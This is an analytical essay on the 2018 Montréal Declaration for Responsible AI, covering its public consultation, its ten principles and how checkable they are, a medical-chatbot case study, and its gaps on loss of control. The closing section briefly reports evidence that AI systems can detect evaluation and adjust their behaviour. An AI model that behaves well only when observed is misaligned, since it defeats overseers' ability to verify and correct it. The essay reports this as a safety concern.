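# The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI and its ten principles

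## What is the Declaration, and what did public consultation change?

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles that the Université de Montréal published on 4 December 2018, after a year of public consultation. The university worked with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research-funding agencies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, helped write the text. According to the Declaration's website, its three aims are an ethical framework for developing and deploying AI, a digital transition that benefits everyone, and a national and international forum for discussion.

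The Declaration binds nobody, so its principles work by persuasion unless lawmakers or professional bodies turn them into rules, as Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) hope they will. Their *Démarche et méthodologie*, the methodology section of the project's final report, addresses the Declaration to any person, civil-society organisation or company that wants to help develop AI responsibly, and to political leaders, elected or appointed. Anyone may sign it. Mila, Montréal's AI research institute, invites all citizens to do so in its notice *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and describes the text as ethical guidelines.

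Other groups had already published AI principles by 2018, and the Montréal organisers based much of their case for the Declaration on citizens' participation. The English text hosted by Montréal InVivo (2021) lists greater legitimacy among the advantages of this approach. The strength of that claim depends on who took part and what they changed.

### The forum and the preliminary version

The project began at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which the university and the Fonds de recherche organised at Montréal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. At its close the organisers presented the preliminary version, a short preamble followed by seven values with one sentence each. Under well-being, the drafters wrote that AI development should ultimately aim at the well-being of all sentient beings, and under knowledge, that it should promote critical thinking and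 guard people against propaganda and manipulation. Dilhac and Abrassart explain that the drafters deliberately kept the wording simple and consensual so that the public could interpret and complete it.

Nine people wrote this draft. Four worked in philosophy or ethics: Marc-Antoine Dilhac and Christine Tappolet of the Université de Montréal, Peter Railton of the University of Michigan, and Martin Gibert, who advised the Montréal data-science institute IVADO. Bengio and Joëlle Pineau of McGill University were the computer scientists. Vincent Gautrais taught law, Pascale Lehoux taught public health, and Guillaume Chicoisne directed IVADO's scientific programmes.

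Dilhac then directed the consultation with Christophe Abrassart, a design scholar. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, Dilhac led the committee that developed the Declaration, and Abrassart led the deliberation with citizens. Dilhac's committee had fourteen scientific members, including all nine people who had written the preliminary version, so those who had chosen the seven values also judged the public's responses to them.

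### Eight citizens and a self-driving car

The organisers called their method co-construction. Most sessions were three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries. The organisers also held day-long workshops that mixed citizens with experts and interested organisations. Each table had a facilitator and started its discussion from a short story set in Québec in 2025. The team used eighteen of these scenarios between February and May 2018, on health, the smart city, education, justice and work.

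Dilhac and Abrassart describe one library discussion group in detail. Its eight members were interested in new technology and also walked and cycled with their families. In their scenario, Montréal has fenced off lanes where self-driving cars travel at 50 km/h, while elsewhere the cars travel at 25. Cyclists who resent the loss of street space disrupt the lanes, knowing that the cars run in an "altruistic" mode that protects people outside the vehicle. In the full version of the story, a man who loves his wife resets her car to protect its driver first, and the car severely injures a cyclist who has thrown herself in front of it.

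The eight began by writing worries on sticky notes, which they linked to the values of the preliminary version. Would it be possible to trace everyone's movements? Would only the better-off enjoy smooth traffic? One worry, that somebody might hack a whole fleet, had no value to go with it, so the participants added one of their own, security. After about 45 minutes of discussion they voted with coloured stickers. The votes settled on three issues:

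- the ease of hacking a centralised traffic system;
- social exclusion, for instance if cars had one setting for poor districts and another for VIPs;
- the loss of spontaneity and freedom of movement.

Next they worked backwards from 2025 to six measures that Québec could adopt in 2018–2020. Dilhac and Abrassart print three of the six: training in collective vigilance, modelled on the driving licence; a committee of several parties with real power to decide on incidents and injustices; and an evaluation of the city plan during the transition. Finally, they wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper for 13 March 2020, with a headline about the "first workshop in autonomous mobility literacy". Québec's public libraries would teach people how to use the cars, how pedestrians, bicycles and lorries would share the street with them, and how to get involved in the city's decision-making committee.

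Dilhac and Abrassart are pleased with this result and contrast it with the Moral Machine, an online MIT experiment that treats the ethics of self-driving cars as a question of whom to hit in an unavoidable accident. Participants at the library table cared more about who gets to use the street. This difference is real, but the organisers had written the dispute over the street into the scenario, with the stated aim of starting a discussion about it. Participants also had a booklet that set out the seven principles and gave examples of possible measures, so some of what they produced was already in the materials they were given.

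A session at the Maison d'Haïti on 25 April 2018 is better evidence that the public could surprise the organisers. Secondary-school students and retired people from the Saint-Michel district discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator and talked about cooking as a way of showing affection, with its "touch of love". Nobody had raised this in other sessions on the same scenario.

### Who took part

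The official count of more than 500 participants is a loose figure. The project team's interim report, issued in June (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), already gives it for the sessions of February to April. Dilhac and Abrassart repeat the number for a period that runs into the autumn, by which time the team had held further events. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018) records 26 people at three tables in Paris on 9 October, who followed the same steps as the library groups. Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*, a dated list of events, adds about fifty union officials and employees who met in Montréal a week later.

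The published demographic data cover fewer people than the headline number of participants. The chart of men and women covers 227 people, split 122 to 105, and the chart of schooling covers 218. Dilhac and Abrassart state that a large majority had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34 years old. This roughly fits the recruitment, which ran through university faculties, research centres, the partners' websites and social networks, and the libraries' local efforts. The dated list includes a winter school with about thirty students and two workshops in an undergraduate course.

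The organisers had set themselves a stricter standard. Dilhac and Abrassart list the greatest possible diversity of social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin within each group among the conditions for good deliberation. Their charts show sex, age, schooling and sector of activity, but not income or ethnic origin, so readers can't tell from them how far the groups met the condition on those two counts. The groups were clearly skewed by age.

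The online consultation reached even fewer people. It used a form with 35 questions, five for each value. In *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, Gibert (2018) reports 83 responses, 17 of them from English speakers. Several respondents already knew a good deal about AI. Gibert also summarises written submissions.

The consultation still had some value. Hundreds of people spent an afternoon or a day debating AI in 2018, and few ethics documents of the time involved comparable participation. But Dilhac and Abrassart refer to "strong" democratic legitimacy in one place and "a certain" democratic legitimacy in another, and the participant figures support the second phrase much better.

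### From seven values to ten principles

In his report, Gibert kept the seven old values as headings and put the relevant new principles beside them in brackets, which makes the revision easy to follow.

| Value in the preliminary version | New principles that Gibert attaches to it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | environment, prudence | remains a principle |
| Autonomy | none | remains a principle |
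| Justice | equity, solidarity, diversity | disappears as a heading |
| Privacy | intimacy | remains, with intimacy added |
| Knowledge | publicity, prudence | disappears as a heading |
| Democracy | publicity, diversity | remains a principle |
| Responsibility | prudence | remains a principle |

Five of the final ten principles continue values from the draft. Four more match proposals that Dilhac and Abrassart trace to the workshops. Participants had used "justice" for two concerns. Concern about discrimination and biased systems became the diversity principle, and concern about sharing the benefits of AI and reducing inequality became the equity principle. Repeated worries about trust and the reliability of AI systems led to the prudence principle. Questions about energy, materials and natural resources led to the environmental sustainability principle.

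The tenth principle, solidarity, is not among the new principles that Dilhac and Abrassart derive from the workshops. Gibert places it under justice. Workshop participants talked at length about human relationships in care and about sharing gains, so the drafters could draw on those discussions, but making solidarity a separate principle looks like their own decision.

Participants asked for a principle of explainability, meaning that people should be able to understand an algorithm's decision, check its criteria and act on it. The final text covers this under democratic participation rather than as a separate principle. "Knowledge" also stopped being a separate principle, and its concern with critical thinking and propaganda now falls under autonomy. Gibert's label "publicity", in the sense of openness to public scrutiny, matches none of the ten final names and may be left over from an intermediate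 draft.

The final list of principles differs from what a count of votes would have produced. The workshop tables most often put responsibility first, followed by autonomy and privacy, and then by well-being, knowledge and justice. Although knowledge and justice ranked close together, the drafters dissolved the knowledge principle and expanded justice into three principles. They kept democracy, which is missing from that ranking. Dilhac and Abrassart write that no algorithm exists for selecting principles, that the drafters also looked for balance and coherence, and that the Declaration is not a plain record of what people said in the workshops. The committee decided what would count as a principle, drawing on concerns and several new headings supplied by the public.

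### Condorcet's theorem

Why ask the public at all, if experts write the text in the end? Dilhac and Abrassart give a mathematical reason among others. It comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who took part in the French Revolution. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Let n people vote, with n odd; let each be right with probability p, and let no vote influence another. The majority is then right with probability

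P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. Nine voters with p = 0.6 reach the correct majority about 73% of the time, and 101 such voters about 98%. Below one half the effect reverses. With p = 0.4 the nine are right only about 27% of the time, and extra voters make matters worse.

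Dilhac and Abrassart recognize that a workshop is not a Condorcet jury, because its members talk to each other and so don't judge independently. They accept this and argue that well-run discussion makes people more competent, which in their view guarantees that each person is more likely than not to be right. Since a discussion group cannot grow very large, they would hold many sessions.

"Guarantees" is too strong. Good information and a good facilitator may raise p, but nothing in the procedure measures it, and Dilhac and Abrassart themselves warn that a group that starts out wary of AI will probably end up hostile to it. Losing independence can also make the majority less reliable. If all nine people in a group adopt the view of one persuasive member who is right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 60% of the time. Holding many sessions helps if the tables' errors are independent.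 A majority of fifteen such tables, each right with probability 0.6, would be right about 79% of the time. But the tables worked from the same seven principles and from scenarios by the same team, so a slant in that material would push them all in the same direction, and adding more tables would not cancel it.

A deeper difficulty is that the theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. Dilhac and Abrassart themselves give the example of a medical application that could cure serious illnesses more effectively by using personal data without consent. They write that such choices favour some moral interests at the expense of others, because people in a democracy hold different values. Even if some answers are better than others, as many philosophers believe, nobody can check whether citizens are right more often than not. The participants also did not vote on a common question. Those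 at different tables discussed different stories and wrote their own proposals, which the team then interpreted.

The simpler argument in the same chapter is better. AI affects everyone's life, so everyone should have a say in where it goes. This argument requires no assumption about accuracy, but it makes who took part matter a great deal, because older people and people with little schooling have as much claim to a say as the students who came.

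### Objections, and the question of industry

Participants and observers asked the organisers hostile questions, and Dilhac and Abrassart print several of them. Some asked who was writing the Declaration and whether it was a rather vain academic exercise. Others asked whether setting principles for AI meant endorsing it, along with the idea that technology can organise society, and why the organisers didn't put their energy into criticism instead.

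The organisers reply that these objections have good historical grounds, but that critics should join the deliberation without undermining it. They write that deploring what AI does to social ties will neither stop innovation nor divert it, and that the purpose of the Declaration is to steer it. This answers the charge of futility better than the charge of endorsement. At a day-long workshop in Montréal, a table of about ten researchers and experts on work, joined by one citizen, had chosen "technological determinism" as one of its three priority issues, meaning the sense of fatality and urgency that leaves no time for an informed democratic debate. The organisers' reply relies on much of that same fatality. So did the format, in which participants were placed in a decade of intensive AI deployment and asked how to govern it. In that exercise, setting conditions for AI was easier than refusing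 it, although participants did ask for the freedom to do without AI tools and not be socially excluded as a result.

Dilhac told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies matter as stakeholders but must stop wanting to write ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. Université de Montréal lists Pineau, a member of his own drafting committee, as both a McGill professor and director of Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal, but *Démarche et méthodologie* gives only her posts at McGill and Mila in its note on the nine drafters. Her Facebook post doesn't prove that the company shaped the text, but a reader would want to know about it because the Declaration's authority rests on its independence from companies.

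The two summaries of the workshops also differ on this subject, and the earlier one is more demanding on two points. In June, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable reported that the great majority of participants wanted to prevent monopolies and to limit the influence of companies "by more coercive and legalistic measures". In the final report, Dilhac and Abrassart write that the majority wanted to prevent monopolies, or even to limit the influence of large companies, but they do not mention coercive measures. The June summary also reported that most participants thought the final decision must remain with a human, while the final report, in December, limited this to cases where fundamental interests are at stake. The autumn sessions, held between the two reports, may account for part of the change, but most of the deliberation took place before June.

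## What do its ten principles require?

The Montréal Declaration (2018) divides its ten principles into 62 numbered articles and includes a page of rules at the front for reading them. The order of the principles implies no ranking, but readers may give one more weight than another when circumstances call for it. They should interpret all ten consistently, and as a general rule one principle stops where the field of another begins. For example, a demand for openness under democratic participation would stop at a patient's medical file, because privacy covers the file. According to the Declaration, people will interpret the text in different ways, though not every interpretation is acceptable, and lawmakers can translate the text into law.

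Dilhac and Abrassart also distinguish a value from a principle. A value is something that matters, such as well-being or autonomy, and a principle is a duty concerning it, such as to increase well-being or to respect autonomy. Whether the duty is to increase a value or to respect it affects which trade-offs are acceptable. Someone whose only duty is to increase well-being may make one person slightly worse off to make many others much better off, but someone who must respect autonomy may not manipulate one person, even if ten others would be freer as a result. The final text blurs the distinction between the two kinds of duty, because its autonomy principle requires developers both to respect people's autonomy and to increase people's control over their lives.

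### Eight principles

The well-being principle covers all sentient beings, so animals count as well as humans. Anyone who builds an AI system to run a poultry shed would have to consider the hens' well-being. Under article 1.4, AI must not become a source of ill-being unless it leads to greater well-being that people could not reach in another way. This test is hard to meet because a developer has to compare the system with every realistic alternative. The Declaration doesn't specify whether the benefit must go to those who suffer.

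The autonomy principle limits what anyone may do in the name of well-being. Dilhac and Abrassart ask whether smart devices may improve people's lives by steering them towards standard habits of eating, working and organising the day. Under article 2.2, nobody may use AI to impose a lifestyle, even indirectly through oppressive surveillance, scoring or incentives. Article 2.3 is stricter and bars public institutions from using AI to promote or discredit any conception of the good life. A government app that rewards people for jogging might breach it, depending on whether fitness counts as such a conception. The web version of the Montréal Declaration omits article 2.3 and has article 2.2 twice. Under article 2.6, developers must not create dependence by capturing people's attention, or by imitating human appearance or voice in ways that could lead people to confuse AI with humans.

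The third principle protects privacy and intimacy. Article 3.2 strictly protects thoughts and emotions from uses of AI that could cause harm, especially moral judgements about people or their way of life. Software that scores employees on their attitude would probably break this rule, but a system that detects pain in a patient who can't speak might be allowed, because the article doesn't ban all reading of emotions. People also have a right to disconnect in their private lives, and AI systems should offer them that option at regular intervals without encouraging them to stay connected. Article 3.6 would change more than any other article under this principle. Under it, access to AI and digital services must not depend on people giving up control or ownership of their personal data. Many free online services would struggle to comply.

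The solidarity principle protects bonds between people and between generations. Under article 4.3, AI should not replace people in work that requires good human relationships, but should make those relationships easier. Under article 4.5, AI development should not encourage cruelty towards robots that look or behave like humans or animals. The Declaration does not claim that such robots suffer. Because the article is part of the solidarity principle, its purpose seems to be to prevent the effect of cruelty on the people who practise it.

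Democratic participation has ten articles, more than any other principle. Under article 5.2, an AI decision that affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation should be justified in language that person understands. The justification should set out the most important factors and take the form people would expect from a human making the same kind of decision. Public authorities and stakeholders must have access to the code of algorithms, including private ones. Anyone who discovers errors, security breaches or unexpected effects must report them to the authorities and to the people affected.

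Article 5.1 requires the workings of such a system to be intelligible to its creators. This sounds equally strict, but the glossary weakens it by counting a system as intelligible when a person with the necessary knowledge can understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. The engineers of a large neural network know its equations and how they trained it, so they could claim to meet this definition even if they couldn't explain why the network rejected a particular loan application.

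The equity principle requires AI to contribute to a just society. The ban on discrimination appears in its article 6.1, although workshop participants' worries about bias had led to the diversity principle. Article 6.4 requires acceptable working conditions at every stage of a system's life, from mining to data processing to recycling. Article 6.5 has the most radical premise, that people who use AI and digital services help the algorithms work and create value, so society should recognise their activity as labour. The Declaration does not say that anyone should pay for it.

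Under the diversity principle, AI must not narrow people's choice of lifestyles and experiences. Developers must avoid using old data to lock people into a profile or a filter bubble, particularly in education, justice and business. For example, a system should not choose what a forty-year-old sees based on the diet books they bought at twenty. Article 7.6 requires a varied supply of AI systems in each category of service to prevent monopolies. No single developer can ensure this, so the duty must fall largely on governments, though the article doesn't mention them.

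The last three principles are prudence, which concerns foreseeing and avoiding harm; responsibility, which keeps human beings accountable for decisions; and sustainable development, which calls for "strong" environmental sustainability. Under weak sustainability, a society may replace lost nature with artificial capital. For example, it can drain a wetland that filters its water and build a treatment plant of equal value. Strong sustainability rules out this exchange. Consumption and pollution have to stay within the planet's limits and the pace at which resources and ecosystems renew themselves.

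The four articles below this heading require less than the heading itself. Data centres and other hardware must aim for the greatest energy efficiency and for lower emissions, with as little waste and damage to ecosystems as possible, but no article caps total consumption. Efficiency may not be enough because of what the Declaration's glossary calls the rebound effect, in which more efficient equipment leads people to use it so much more that the total pressure on resources grows. If engineers halve the energy needed for each request to an AI system and people then send three times as many, total consumption rises by half. A company could therefore comply fully with the article on efficiency and still breach the principle above it.

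### Which articles can anyone check?

Some articles are specific enough for an inspector to check. For article 5.9, on identifying chatbots, an inspector could ask ordinary users of a service whether they are talking to a person. Article 5.8, which says people should know when an AI system has made a decision that affects them, could be checked in a similar way. For article 5.4, on reporting errors, the inspector would compare a company's internal record of errors with what it reported. Article 3.3 is only partly checkable. An inspector could see whether a system offers an option to disconnect, but "regular intervals" could mean every hour or every month.

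Many other articles state only an aim. AI development must reduce social inequalities (6.3) and help eliminate relationships of domination (6.2), but the Declaration gives no baseline, measure or date, so a firm that sells accounting software could not tell from article 6.3 whether it had complied.

Even the specific articles can require different things depending on the language, because the French text, Déclaration de Montréal (2018), differs from the English one at several points.

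| Article | English text | French text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6, imitation of humans | appearance, voice and other characteristics | human appearance |
| 3.3, disconnection | people must always have the right | people must always have the choice |
| 3.6, access to services | must not depend on giving up control or ownership of data | must not depend on giving up ownership of data |
| 5.9, chatbots | users should be able to identify them easily | users must be able to identify them easily |
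| 7.1, uniform behaviour and opinions | AI must not lead to them | AI should not lead to them |

Neither the English nor the French version is stricter throughout. The difference in article 2.6 matters now that AI systems can hold a phone conversation in a convincing human voice. The English text plainly covers such calls, while the French text covers them only if "appearance" includes sound.

Developers are more likely to encounter the principles through a tool than through the Declaration's text. In *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021) turned the ten principles into a questionnaire for teams that design and manage AI systems. They wrote it for Obvia, a Québec research network on the social effects of AI, after an organisation commissioned a tool related to the Declaration. An English translation followed in October 2025. For each question, the team chooses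 an answer on a scale from "A lot" to "No", or ticks "Don't know" or "Not applicable", and then suggests improvements.

This guide covers only some of the checkable duties. It includes a question, close to article 5.4, on whether the team has planned to notify authorities and affected people quickly of breaches, leaks and operational errors. It also includes one on whether users can easily disconnect, but omits the reminder at regular intervals. None of its ten headings has a question on whether users can identify a chatbot or whether people know that an AI system made a decision about them. The first principle covers sentient beings, but every question under well-being is about "clients or users".

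### Melody, the medical chatbot

Dilhac and Abrassart apply their moral vocabulary to Melody, a phone chatbot that suggests diagnoses based on the symptoms users describe. Melody could be very practical where public health care is hard to reach, but Dilhac and Abrassart don't think convenience alone justifies putting it on the market.

The first question is about autonomy. Should Melody give users every possible diagnosis, even if they can't understand the information? In medical ethics, it is widely accepted that doctors must enable patients to make a free and informed decision. Dilhac and Abrassart object that Melody can't make sure users understand the diagnosis or how urgently they need treatment. Today's chatbots can explain a diagnosis in simpler words and ask follow-up questions, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2018. It still partly holds, because a frightened user can close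 the app halfway through. A full list of possible diseases may also cause the anxiety that article 1.5 warns against.

Privacy raises the question of what happens to the symptoms that people describe to Melody. Dilhac told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that privacy may count for less in medicine if using the data helps to improve patients' health and each person consents. Melody could meet both conditions, but the second removes most of the conflict, since the privacy principle already protects people's control over their own data. A harder case is a medical application that cures serious illnesses with data that people never agreed to share. Dilhac's conditions would rule it out, whereas in the 2018 report he and Abrassart leave that choice to society as a whole.

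Consent is also doubtful if Melody is the only medical help within reach, because someone with chest pains and no doctor nearby will accept almost any terms. This is why article 3.6 forbids making access conditional on giving up control of the data.

Equity and solidarity conflict over Melody. Melody could give isolated people a faster diagnosis, which equity favours because it reduces their disadvantage. Under solidarity, AI should not replace people where relationships matter, and health systems must consider patients' relationships with family and staff. Even assuming that Melody is more accurate than a doctor, Dilhac and Abrassart ask what a patient would lose, and whether society should instead train more doctors and organise health care more fairly. In a village without a doctor, Melody replaces nobody at first, so the conflict starts when a health ministry uses it as a reason not to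 send a doctor.

The reading rules exclude some versions of Melody. A chatbot that poses as a human nurse, or whose owner sells users' symptom data without asking, breaches several articles and gains no support from any other principle, so there is nothing to weigh. The rules don't settle whether to pay for Melody or for doctors. Equity and solidarity both apply to the diagnosis of a lonely patient, so the instruction to stop one principle where the other begins doesn't separate them. The wording doesn't help much either. Article 4.3 uses "should" and article 6.3 uses "must", but the Declaration never makes "must" a tie-breaker, and a "should" in one language version is sometimes a "must" in the other.

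The permission to vary the weights leaves the decisive step open, as a small calculation shows. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, describe a method in which a team scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results, with weights that sum to one. Suppose that Melody scores 0.9 on equity and 0.3 on solidarity, while hiring doctors, which takes years, scores 0.5 and 0.9. These numbers are invented. If w is the weight of equity and 1 − w the weight of solidarity, the totals are

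Melody: 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

Doctors: 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.4w

The two are equal at w = 0.6. Melody ranks higher when w is above that, and the doctors rank higher when it is below. A reader of the Declaration may choose 0.5 or 0.7 and still comply with the reading rules. Sanderson and colleagues add that the scores can be subjective, since it's hard to express something like equality as a precise number.

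### Who decides the hard cases?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes this a general objection to AI ethics documents. He points out that there is no universally accepted hierarchy of principles and that some conflicts are true dilemmas, which principles can't resolve. Developers have to interpret words such as "fairness" as they see fit, and agreement on the words doesn't justify the detailed rules that each team derives from them. Medicine also works with broad principles, but it has a common aim, professional bodies that judge difficult cases, and a duty to the patient. Private AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Melody does part of a doctor's job for a company that has none of a doctor's obligations.

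The objection is right about the Declaration, as the calculation shows, but a fixed ranking would be worse. If privacy always came before well-being, a trivial gain in privacy would outweigh any number of cured patients. Reversing the order would permit any intrusion that made people slightly healthier. Dilhac and Abrassart reject rankings for this kind of reason, and they don't expect unique or final solutions. Peterson (2024), in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that a dilemma has more than one defensible answer, because it always requires a sacrifice. However, he places the Declaration among analyses of general principles and warns that work on legislation and governance principles overlooks the details of specific cases. Reasonable people may disagree about how much privacy to give up for an app that tracks infections in a pandemic, but it would be unreasonable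 to give privacy no value at all.

There is also a middle way between a ranking and an open choice. Sanderson and colleagues take six conditions from bioethics for overriding one principle in favour of another. Applied to a company that wants to keep Melody's users' medical histories in order to improve its diagnoses, they would run as follows:

- the company has a stronger justification for putting health first than for putting privacy first;
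- the histories have a realistic chance of improving the diagnoses;
- no morally better alternative exists;
- the company intrudes on privacy as little as the purpose allows;
- it minimises the harm that results;
- it treats everyone affected impartially.

A list like this would make the Declaration more useful, because a company would have to give reasons that others could examine. Teams could still reach different answers. Sanderson and colleagues note that one team may try to maximise total benefit while another puts the worst-off first. If the histories improved diagnoses for most users but exposed a small, already vulnerable group to discrimination, the first team might go ahead and the second might refuse.

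The drafters' main reply is that neither team should have the last word. For Dilhac and Abrassart, a choice of this kind belongs to all members of a democratic society, and experts should only inform it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to deliberation that Dilhac co-edited, applies the same idea to local workshops. It says that deliberation need not end in consensus, but can identify common directions, remaining disagreements and the reasons for those disagreements.

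This is a good answer to who has the right to decide, but it helps little when people still disagree. Somebody must then vote, rule or give way, and the reading rules provide no procedure for that. A company can also release Melody long before any public has deliberated about it. Its developers might then turn to the questionnaire by Marchildon and colleagues. They could truthfully tick "A lot" both for whether their system reduces inequalities and for whether it can replace employees who deal with people. They would then be asked to suggest improvements under each heading, but the form has no rule for choosing between the two.

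## Do its principles cover the dangers of highly capable AI that Bengio now warns about?

The Declaration covers only some of these dangers. It has rules about misuse, testing and who is responsible for harm caused by AI, but none about the possibility that people could lose control of AI, which is the main danger in Bengio's recent warnings. Most of the relevant rules fall under the prudence and responsibility principles.

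### Prudence and unlikely disasters

The prudence principle requires everyone involved in AI development to anticipate the harmful consequences of AI systems as far as possible and to take appropriate measures to avoid them. Under this general duty, the Montréal Declaration has five articles:

- 8.1 calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses, in view of dual use, the capacity of the same research or system to serve both beneficial and harmful ends.
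- 8.2 makes it prudent to restrict open access to an algorithm, and its publication, when misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable.
- 8.3 sets strict requirements of reliability, security and integrity that a system must meet before it goes on the market. The tests must be open to public authorities and stakeholders, and must not themselves harm people.
- 8.4 requires developers to prevent the misuse of user data and keep personal data confidential.
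- 8.5 asks public institutions and businesses in dangerous sectors to publish the errors and flaws they discover, worldwide.

The two conditions in article 8.2 cause trouble with rare disasters. Suppose that a company wants to publish two programs. One helps people to tamper with the brakes of cars, and there is a 90% chance that somebody will use it to kill ten people. The other helps people to design viruses, and there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will use it to kill a million. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives

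Brake program: 0.9 × 10 = 9 expected deaths

Virus program: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The virus program is more than a hundred times worse by this measure, but only the brake program clearly meets the high-probability condition.

A defender of the article can point out that it describes one case in which restriction is prudent and doesn't forbid restriction in others. Neither the general duty to anticipate harm nor article 8.1 sets a threshold of probability, so a company that kept the virus program secret would be acting in the spirit of the principle. Article 5.5 has a better test. It opens the code of public authorities' decision-making algorithms to everyone, except for algorithms that present a high risk of serious danger if misused, however unlikely the misuse.

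Article 8.2 can also be read as referring either to the chance that a typical customer misuses a company's program or to the chance that any customer does. If a million people download a program, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The company could therefore call misuse very unlikely if it considers a typical customer, but probable if it considers all its customers together.

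Under article 5.10, by contrast, AI research should remain open and accessible to all. A researcher who wished to publish the virus program could cite this article and argue that prudence limits openness only in the cases that article 8.2 describes. This is a poor reading because it makes the general duty redundant, but the text doesn't exclude it.

The Asilomar AI Principles address the problem better. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published these 23 principles after a conference in California in January 2017. One requires that efforts to plan for and reduce AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, be proportional to the risks' expected impact, which would give the virus program priority.

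A weakness of this kind of rule is that anyone can imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster and use it to demand secrecy. Critics call such reasoning a Pascal's wager, after the argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, rejects this comparison for the risk of human extinction from AI, pointing to the technology's rapid progress. But the 0.1% figure still needs evidence for any particular program.

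### Who is to blame when a reliable system fails?

The responsibility principle says that AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings when somebody has to make a decision. It also has five articles:

- 9.1: only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations, and for the resulting actions.
- 9.2: a human must take the final decision, freely and with the relevant information, when it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, and when time and circumstances permit.
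- 9.3: human beings must always make the decision to kill, and may not transfer responsibility for it to an AI system.
- 9.4: people who authorise an AI system to commit a crime or an offence, or who negligently allow it to do so, are responsible.
- 9.5: when a system does harm although it is proven to be reliable and people used it as intended, it is not reasonable to blame those involved in its development or use.

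The online consultation had asked about autonomous weapons. Gibert reports that a very large majority of respondents rejected weapons that could kill a human or an animal on their own, often with exclamation marks. Several wanted a legal ban. A few would have let such machines kill animals to control a population, and one asked why a weapon that decides better than a human should be prohibited. Article 9.3 falls short of a ban. If an officer sends out a drone to kill anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley, the officer has decided to kill, but the drone picks the victims. The article doesn't specify whether the officer's decision is enough to satisfy it.

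Many respondents also wanted a human to have the final decision in general. Those who disagreed thought that AI might be more precise and less biased, that humans are corruptible, or that an emergency might leave no time for a human to decide. Article 9.2 allows for emergencies, but it omits a more modest demand in Gibert's summary, that a human should at least be able to stop an autonomous system. One respondent asked for an off switch, which no article requires.

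Article 9.5 depends heavily on the word "reliable". The Declaration's glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, "strictly superior to chance". The 51% threshold only makes sense for a choice between two options, since a system that picks one of ten diseases beats chance at 11%. A system that is right in 90% of cases counts as reliable, but it gets 1,000 of every 10,000 cases wrong. At 51%, it would get 4,900 wrong. As long as everyone used the system as intended, article 9.5 makes it unreasonable to blame the people who built or used it, even though the developers knew the error rate in advance. Article 9.1 rules out blaming the system.

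Other articles narrow this gap. Under article 8.3, a health ministry can demand a success rate far above 90% before it allows a system to be used on patients, but the article's word "strict" has no number attached. Article 9.2 puts a doctor between the recommendation and the patient. If doctors catch 80% of the 1,000 errors, 200 remain, and doctors who see a system succeed nine times out of ten may stop checking it. Negligent people may still be responsible under article 9.4, but it concerns only crimes and offences, and an honest misdiagnosis is usually neither.

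Nobody may deserve blame for the remaining 200 errors, just as people don't blame a laboratory for every false result from a test with a known error rate. But patients need to know who will pay for their treatment, and article 9.5 doesn't cover that. Asked on the online form who is responsible for the consequences of AI development, respondents most often named developers, companies and government.

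Bengio's recent proposals put the cost on developers. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for governments to license frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and to require liability insurance, as they do in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. An insurer would presumably charge more to cover 1,000 errors than to cover ten, which would give the developer a reason to improve a system that already counts as reliable. The insurance requirement could be compatible with article 9.5 if the insurance paid victims regardless of fault. If victims had to prove fault first, a developer could use the reasoning of article 9.5 as a defence, and the insurer would rarely pay.

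### An article on verification, but none on control

Article 5.7, under democratic participation, is the closest the Declaration comes to addressing loss of control. It requires that people be able to verify at all times that AI systems are doing what they were programmed for and what they are used for. This is demanding because it covers systems in daily use as well as those in a laboratory. But finding that a system is misbehaving doesn't stop it. Verification also becomes unreliable if a system behaves well only when observed, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

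The Declaration's preamble names a different "first danger" of AI, the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. It warns against an old dream of ruling society by algorithm. This danger comes from people trusting AI too much rather than from AI escaping their control.

Loss of control was already a familiar subject in 2018. The Asilomar principles warn against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI capabilities and require strict safety and control measures for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. They also state that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions. In other areas they are less thorough than the Declaration. For example, they don't address environmental sustainability.

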